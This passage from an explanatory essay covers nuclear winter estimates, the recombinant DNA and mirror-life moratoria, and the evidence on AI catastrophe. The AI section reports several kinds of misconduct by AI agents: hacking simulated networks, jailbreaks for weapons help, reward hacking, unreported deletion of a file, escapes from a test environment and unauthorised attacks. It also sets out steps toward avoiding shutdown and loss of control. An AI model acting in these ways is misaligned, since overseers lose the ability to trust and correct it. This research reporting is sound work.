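| Fuel load | 11 tonnes for each person in a crowded city | Taken from a typical American suburb |
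| Fire | Burns 13 square kilometres per bomb, as at Hiroshima | Spreads according to a model of fire and wind |
| Soot that gets high enough to matter | 5 Tg | 0.20 to 0.24 Tg |
| Effect on temperature | 1.25°C of cooling | Small and brief |

The Los Alamos team also simulated putting 5 Tg of soot directly into the stratosphere. The temperature fell by as much as 2°C, so their climate model was at least as sensitive as Robock's. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the estimates of how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which differ by a factor of more than 20.

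Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. Reisner and colleagues defended their results in a published response. The choice of a suburb looks like the weakest part of their study, since a suburb has less to burn and is less likely to produce a firestorm. But Toon and Robock had no direct measurements of the cities they studied either. More fuel doesn't always mean a fiercer fire, because collapsed buildings burn slowly and a very dense fire can run short of oxygen.

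The estimate also depends on which historical fire researchers use as a model. Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki burned about a quarter as much area, probably because there was less fuel and hills shielded part of the city from the heat. If Toon and Robock had based their calculation on Nagasaki and changed nothing else, they would have got little more than 1 Tg of soot. If smoke from the weaker fires also rose less high, the effect on the climate would have been smaller still.

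According to Hobbs and Radke, early studies assumed that rain would immediately remove half the smoke, and Turco and his co-authors later suggested 10% to 25%. This change less than doubles the amount of smoke left, so it can't explain a factor of 20. But nobody has measured how well rain removes soot from a nuclear fire. Moisture washes out soot, but it also releases heat when it condenses, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher.

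In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, Los Alamos's rival laboratory, also simulated the fires. When the smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres, it had a negligible effect on the climate, but fiercer fires sent more smoke into the upper troposphere and caused more cooling. Wagman's team found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though it ended sooner than in the earlier studies. These results make it fairly clear that both sides could be right about the fires they chose to simulate. To find out which fires are closer to those of a real war, someone would have to survey what is in the cities and learn when it would burn as a firestorm.

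### Estimates of famine

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, assumed various amounts of soot and calculated the effects on food. They used a climate model to predict the weather, and crop and fishery models to predict how much food each country could produce. They then calculated how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year if countries stopped trading food.

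| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row of the table, far more people starve than die in the explosions, and most of those who starve live in countries that were not attacked. These estimates are the main reason nuclear winter still matters so much, but each is based on an amount of soot that Los Alamos researchers would dispute. If 100 bombs put only 0.2 Tg into the stratosphere, most of the 255 million famine deaths in the first row would not occur.

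The food models add further uncertainty. Governments might ration food, slaughter livestock and plant hardier crops, or they might hoard what they had and fight over the rest. Researchers know much more about how crops respond to gradual warming than to sudden cooling, and they can't infer the effects of cooling by reversing the results for warming. The worst case also assumes a war with 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as in the largest war in the National Academies' review.

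### The National Academies' review

Congress called for the review in 2021, partly because recent studies contradicted each other. The committee published it in June 2025. The review described four possible conflicts, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and assumed that countries would use about half their stockpiles. Many earlier studies had modeled much larger wars than today's arsenals would allow.

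The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how any of these wars would affect the climate or food supplies. It concluded that missing data and untested models prevented precise predictions. In its view, scientists understand fairly well how the climate would respond, but know much less about the fires at the start of the chain of events and how societies would behave at the end. It thought uncertainty was greatest on the subjects where governments most need answers.

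This conclusion was honest but not very useful. Even a wide range, with the assumptions behind each end, would have given governments more information than no estimate. Readers could easily mistake the lack of a number for a lack of danger. Committee members seem to have had some opinion about the outcome. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they said at the launch that only the larger wars were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that the effect of smaller ones would depend on the circumstances.

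The committee mainly recommended a series of model comparisons, in which several teams give their different models the same inputs, as climate scientists have done for decades. Any differences in the results must then come from the models. Teams studying fires would find upper and lower limits for the soot, climate modellers would work through that range, and researchers modelling crops and then trade would do the same with the results from the previous step. This would be a big improvement on the exchange between Robock and Reisner, whose groups used different fuel loads and argued about the results.

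But the models may share an omission. Smoke from the Australian fires seems to have damaged the ozone layer through chlorine reactions on the surface of its particles. According to the National Academies, no published study of nuclear war had included these reactions.

### Bias on both sides

Teller became the best-known critic of nuclear winter and called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that there were too many uncertainties to know whether the climate would cool, though he didn't deny that it might. Teller had helped found Livermore and strongly supported American nuclear superiority, so he had other reasons to dislike Sagan's conclusions.

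The historian Andrew Ross thinks this pattern has continued. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), he argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have played them down. Ross says the laboratories benefit from the ability to launch a successful first strike. The case for that ability is much weaker if such a strike would also starve the country that launched it. Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists don't work with the civilian researchers who have studied the subject for decades.

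Some of Ross's evidence is persuasive. In 2023 Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, was addressing the National Academies committee when he moved from a technical question to national security and urged scientists to be "very even handed". Ross replies that being impartial doesn't mean preferring the milder estimate. He is right, and the same principle applies equally to Sagan's margin of safety, which favoured the more severe one.

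But some of the theory's critics did not work on weapons. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. Sagan had also thanked Rathjens for discussing or reviewing his article. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject was notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity".

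The laboratories have also sometimes disagreed with each other, since Livermore found a larger effect than Los Alamos. Both nuclear weapons agencies and opponents of nuclear weapons have funded research on nuclear winter. In the 1980s the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency paid for some of it. More recently, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, funded the Los Alamos and Livermore studies and the National Academies review. Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for a study that found serious cooling, and many of the scientists who predict such cooling have openly campaigned for disarmament.

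Interests like these are a good reason to check who chose the assumptions and whether they all push the results in the same direction. But we can't tell from them whether Los Alamos assumed too little fuel or Toon and Robock assumed too much. Scientists can settle that only by measuring the fuel, and their opponents should be able to repeat the measurement.

### What governments did with the warning

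Congress held hearings on the climatic effects of nuclear war in 1982, 1984 and 1985, ordered the Defense Department to report on the subject, and passed a law that required joint studies with the Soviet Union. In its 1985 report, the department said the possible effects on the climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. It took this to mean that the United States should keep its deterrent as strong as ever.

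Scouras and colleagues show that others also found support in nuclear winter for what they already believed. Sagan used it to argue for deep cuts in weapons, and President Reagan for missile defence. Soviet officials used it to attack the American idea of a limited nuclear war, although an expert witness told Congress there was no public sign that it had affected their own military plans.

Some scientists later said that the idea of nuclear winter helped end the Cold War, or persuaded the superpowers to reduce their arsenals. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence of this. Ross writes that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took the idea much more seriously than the Reagan administration did. This may well be true, but Gorbachev had many other reasons to want fewer weapons, so his concern doesn't show that the idea changed what he did.

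The case that nuclear winter research had influence is stronger for countries without nuclear weapons. In 2017 the United Nations adopted a treaty that bans them, and according to Ross, the danger to the climate was an important part of its supporters' reasoning. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel's report, due in 2027, will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from a workshop in Stockholm that June, calls for parallel work to make sure governments use such findings.

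The panel may not have much new data. No American federal agency had started a research programme in response to the National Academies' review, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture that Toon gave at Stanford in October. Satellites could now measure the volume of buildings in likely target cities, which would improve fuel estimates, and aircraft could sample more wildfire smoke. No one had yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

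## Pausing research before the evidence is in: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In the 1970s a group of molecular biologists became worried about their own experiments and stopped them for several months, with almost no evidence that the experiments were dangerous. They could do this because they were running the experiments themselves, whereas scientists who study nuclear winter can warn governments about a war but can't stop one. Biologists are now trying to hold back again, this time from creating mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody yet knows how to make.

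### Berg's experiment and the 1974 moratorium

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues joined DNA from different organisms into a single molecule, now called recombinant DNA. Part of it came from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in hamsters. Berg planned to put the molecule into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts, other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory and do harm, and persuaded him to halt the experiment.

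Easier methods soon let many more laboratories do such work. The National Academy of Sciences formed a committee under Berg, which published a letter in July 1974 asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was judging a potential danger with few data. Biologists disagreed about whether they needed a moratorium while they examined the risks, but they kept to it.

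Berg said in 2015 that the committee's members had believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that none of them could say the risk was zero. They had no upper bound to go with their low estimate. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, but biologists had no comparable theory for predicting what a new combination of genes would do in someone's intestines.

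### Asilomar and graded containment

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter. But according to the blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008), he firmly opposed any regulation by the time of the meeting, and the others overruled him.

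They agreed that most of the research could resume if each experiment's containment matched its estimated hazard. A few experiments, such as those using genes for powerful toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were still off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976.

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle of its three grades, fewer than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside with the new DNA. One approved strain needed nutrients that the gut doesn't supply. An escape would be dangerous only if both barriers failed,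 and they would mostly fail for different reasons.

The estimate of the hazard was the weak point. Without data, the biologists made a sensible guess, based largely on how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. DNA from a monkey needed stricter containment than DNA from a frog, because it seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Neither the committee nor the conference set an acceptable risk limit like Compton's, and they had no probability to compare with one.

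The NIH enforced the guidelines by making them a condition of its grants, which few university biologists could do without. It could not enforce them on private companies this way, though many promised to comply. The rules also made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory with the highest level of containment, and the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Genentech instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules restricted much less, and produced human insulin the same year.

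### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The safety record alone could not show that the rules were unnecessary, because the rules might have kept people safe. Biologists therefore tested the danger directly. When volunteers swallowed the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it generally disappeared from their bodies within days. Infectious disease specialists reviewed the evidence at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the strain could hardly become an epidemic germ by accident, since even adding genes that help other bacteria cause disease had not made it dangerous.

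At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested something close to the original fear. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice but does not infect people, into the bacteria and gave them to mice. This let them test a near worst case without endangering anyone. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, and even the most infectious form of the cloned DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself.

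The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of the 1970s. In 2007 Berg said that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach".

He was right to separate the two judgements. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment has a 2% chance of starting an epidemic, that a pause would reveal the danger in time, and that the epidemic would do 1,000 times as much harm as the pause. The pause then prevents, on average, 20 times as much harm as it causes. But after about 98 of every 100 such pauses, scientists would find that there had been nothing to fear. If people counted each of those pauses as a mistake, they would give up a policy that was working.

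This defence doesn't excuse every pause. Critics could fairly blame biologists for ignoring evidence they already had, or for keeping rules after the evidence had gone against them. The first criticism has some merit, because most people at the conference were molecular biologists, and the people who knew most about intestinal infections did not review the question thoroughly until two years later. Biologists learned little about the hazard during the seven-month moratorium, but it gave them time to agree on rules. Most of the reassurance came later, from research carried out under those rules.

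### Who was missing from Asilomar

Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, a model that has acquired "near-mythic" status. Critics object that most of the people deciding whether to resume the research wanted to do it. Journalists attended, but no one represented the public that would bear the risk.

The public soon got involved anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, studied the question for months, then let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This suggests the scientists could have included outsiders earlier without losing the research.

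The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to make biological weapons using genetic engineering. The Asilomar rules might prevent a careless scientist from releasing bacteria by accident, but they could not stop a government from making dangerous bacteria on purpose.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. By itself it would work just as an ordinary bacterium does, but it would interact very differently with other life.

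Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, much as a right-handed glove fits only a right hand. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which the body had trouble cutting up mirror proteins, which it must do before it can mount a full immune response. The proteins also did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through small breaks in the skin and gut all the time, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Many kinds of animals and plants might have the same weakness.

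Outside the body, viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might not be able to eat them. Mirror bacteria could not use much of the food around them, but some simple nutrients have no handedness and would feed both kinds. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

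Nobody can check predictions about mirror life against a real organism. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so there is no natural test like the one cosmic rays provided for particle colliders. Biologists can't yet build even an ordinary cell from non-living parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports an estimate that making a mirror organism within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak calls a mirror organism "quite some ways" off, and the estimates range from 10 to 50 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

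### The December 2024 warning

Adamala and her 37 co-authors came from ten countries and included immunologists and ecologists as well as synthetic biologists. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious, which makes their warning more credible. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm for the idea faded once synthetic biologists discussed it with people in other fields, a conversation that the scientists at Asilomar had largely postponed.

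Adamala and colleagues published their article in *Science* alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse summarise the case by saying that the risks are uncertain but "it is best not to find out". Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one.

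They also rejected the Asilomar solution. Biologists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, a stricter safeguard than needing nutrients that the gut doesn't supply. But the bacterium might evolve to survive without that nutrient, or someone might remove the safeguard on purpose. A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria. Under the 1976 standard of one survivor in 100 million, a spill could leave 10,000 of them alive. That was tolerable for gut bacteria because a few survivors would probably die out, but it wouldn't be if one survivor could multiply with hardly any natural enemies.

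The proposed ban was otherwise narrow. It covered research aimed at mirror organisms and a few late steps towards them, such as making a complete mirror genome. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new limits on the study of individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs. Mirror bacteria might have been useful for making these drugs, but chemists can make the molecules in other ways.

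### Objections to the warning

Some researchers thought it imprudent to raise the alarm so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or dangerous, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a ban is least disruptive before anyone has built a career or a company on the work, and waiting for a demonstration makes little sense if the demonstration could cause a disaster.

A better objection is that the danger depends on several untested steps. A mirror bacterium would have to find enough food, compete with natural microbes, evade immune systems and then cause disease. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which participants disagreed about most of these steps. Some said they lacked significant evidence for judging the threat, and one thought it premature to choose measures to reduce the risk. Participants also raised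 survivorship bias. Biologists study organisms that succeeded, while the fossil record is full of ones that failed, so biologists may overestimate how well a new organism would do. This is a selection effect too, but it exaggerates the danger.

These doubts show that "we cannot rule it out" is not an estimate of the probability, but they don't show that the probability is low either. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by testing how immune systems respond to agreed mirror molecules in animals or lab-grown tissue, which would not require a living mirror cell. A strong immune response would make the case for a ban much weaker. Such tests would be less informative about how a whole organism would fare in soil or the sea.

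### Funders and governments in 2025 and 2026

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded work in that direction. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded almost $4 million to two universities to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that further progress could allow more people to attempt it.

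The strongest official action so far is a United States Government (2026) policy, issued on 20 July, that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to this category. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't mention mirror genomes or other late steps towards making such organisms, and it leaves privately funded research to a working group.

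The ban on mirror organisms does little harm, but the rest of the policy may do much more. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was expected to take effect in mid-November and that the American Society for Microbiology warned it would hinder responses to future outbreaks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. It adds that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now.

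### Why restraint was possible

| | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Mirror life in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A modest but growing number of laboratories | Nobody yet |
| Funders' power | NIH grants depended on following the rules | US federal agencies may not pay for it, but private and foreign money is outside the ban |
| Substitutes | Safer bacteria, and in some cases synthetic genes | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
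| Benefits lost under a permanent ban | Very large, including new drugs and much of modern biology | Modest, as far as anyone can tell |
| Ways to test the danger | Weakened bacteria and a mouse virus | Individual molecules, but no living mirror cell |

The benefits of the research explain much of the difference between the two outcomes. Biologists would not have given up recombinant DNA for good, so they needed rules that let them continue. They can ban mirror organisms and still keep most of what they want from mirror-life research. Restraint is harder when researchers value the dangerous experiment itself. In 2012 flu scientists agreed to a 60-day pause on work that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Some of them thought the experiments were essential for preparing for a pandemic, and the dispute over such research has continued since.

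The mirror-life ban has also been easier to keep so far than the 1974 moratorium. Berg and his colleagues stopped experiments they were ready to do, whereas nobody has yet had to give up a mirror organism they were close to making. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some scientists may pursue one anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. A single success anywhere could be enough to cause the harm, so placing conditions on American grants is less useful than it was in 1976.

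Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States work openly with China and promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. The July policy also encourages other countries to stop dangerous research, but it forbids federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which include China, according to 虎嗅网. This ban will make it harder to carry out the shared risk assessments that Kalra and colleagues recommend.

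## What the evidence for AI catastrophe consists of

Unlike the biologists worried about mirror life, AI researchers have many working systems to test, and they publish new results almost every week. But the systems they fear most don't exist yet, so they have to infer how those might behave from the behavior of today's models.

Writers on AI risk usually divide the possible catastrophes into three pathways. In the misuse pathway, people use AI to do harm, for example by attacking power grids or making biological weapons. In the misalignment pathway, AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend. In the structural pathway, harm comes from many AI systems and institutions interacting, even if each works as intended.

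### Hacking and other measured abilities

The best evidence on misuse concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, that AI agents try to break into. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or command line. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

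By December AISI had built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

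The test's conditions limit what we can conclude from it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so it measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network, and a real security team might have noticed the attack and stopped it. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off and failed every time, so the newer models are clearly much better at this kind of attack.

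Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes separate tests, some on real software and hardware. On the hard challenges in that group, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Breaking into one company's network is a serious crime but not a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would probably have to hit many essential services at once, do lasting damage, and stay ahead of defenders who can use the same models. AISI's result suggests that each break-in is getting easier, but provides little evidence that attackers could do the rest. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

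The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, measures how often people succeed when they try to trick a model into helping with such weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a success rate of 2.9% per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of tricking GPT-6.2 Astra at least once in about 24 tries. But the test measures how well the safeguards hold, not how much the answers would help. The model's answer might be wrong, and someone with a correct answer would still need materials and laboratory skill.

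### Cheating, alone and in company

Misalignment is easiest to observe as reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task. In December 2026, Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

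InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Such rates depend heavily on the test and on how closely people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audits 22 models on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. It reports cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, whereas an earlier study had found it in 3.4%. Even for behaviour that people can count, the two audits differed by a factor of about eleven, though they did not cover the same models.

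A low rate in one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that performed best in Gray Swan's test, carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

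Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The design probably made cheating look more contagious than it would be in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only passing solution an agent could see. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

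Agents have also broken rules outside simulations. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. The next month, AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its evaluations (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

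### From cheating to loss of control

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes in the title an inference that many people draw from such results. It is reasonable as far as it goes, but a cheating agent is still a long way from one that people can't control. To get there, an AI system would have to take several further steps:

1. It pursues an unintended aim across many tasks, instead of taking a shortcut when it happens to meet one.
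2. That aim gives it a reason to gain resources or to avoid being switched off.
3. It can obtain computing power and keep itself running without its developer.
4. It survives after people discover it and try hard to stop it.
5. It gains so much control over things people depend on that they can't recover.

The evidence on the first step is mixed. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. These results look more like agents copying the local custom than pursuing an aim. Anthropic's research from August is more worrying because, according to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training went on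 to more serious misbehaviour.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation group METR, bears on the third and fourth steps. In 25 of the incidents, agents exceeded their authority and deceived someone. The most severe came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal copy of itself outside its developer's control. But keeping such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down "appears well beyond the agents’ observed capabilities". The case for the fifth step rests on argument, without direct evidence.

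Uncertainty builds up along the chain. If we knew only that each step had a probability between 10% and 90%, given the ones before it, the probability of all five could be anywhere between one in 100,000 and 59%. Better evidence on the first step alone would hardly narrow that range. The list also describes a single system, and a step that is very unlikely for one agent may still happen somewhere if companies run millions of them.

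Records of ordinary accidents can't fill the gap, because even a perfect record would cover lost files and broken software, not loss of control. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures.

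### Groups of agents

The structural pathway is the most recent to be tested in the laboratory. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. The task was to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 test cases, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient.

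Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. These results don't establish that more capable models make more dangerous teams, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, three points, on a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation.

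Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task but explained the difference on the second task less well. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

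In those teams every agent worked towards the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different person to serve, in 77 scenarios where the people shared something scarce, such as a clinic's appointments. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. When one Claude Opus 5 agent acted for all of them, it achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As teams grew, a larger share of agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen did.

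Both studies are good evidence that tests of single agents can't predict how groups will behave. They are weak evidence about structural catastrophe, which people usually imagine as companies and governments handing over decisions until nobody can take them back. That is far more serious than a badly shared computing budget. The failures were also often easy to fix. In the clinic, a few extra instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, better than a single agent acting for everyone. But nobody designs or manages an economy full of agents as a whole, so nobody would be in a position to give all of them such instructions.

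### Extinction

No experiment can show how often AI causes extinction, and even indirect tests may require building systems powerful enough to be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) asks whether theory could be used to assess the risk instead, and takes no position on whether the risk is real.

One claim is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. The argument is that people can't perfectly specify what they value, that an imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people would not survive if it took enough of the world apart, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would overcome any restrictions on it.

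To test this argument, a mathematical model would need to include everything the argument depends on. It would have to represent human values as more than a single number, allow almost anything in its world to change, and include the possibility of extinction and at least one way of escaping restrictions. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, but experts can only prove things about fairly simple models. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

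This explains well why nobody has a calculation for AI like the one for igniting the atmosphere. But "invisible" is probably too strong, and the paper allows that researchers could study parts of the problem separately. Cheating agents are evidence for the first part of the argument, since a faulty test is an imperfectly specified goal. The argument also assumes unlimited power to pursue a goal, so even if it is correct, it can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is with AI that people could actually build.

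Most estimates of that probability come from asking experts. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording of the question changed the answer by at least a factor of two.

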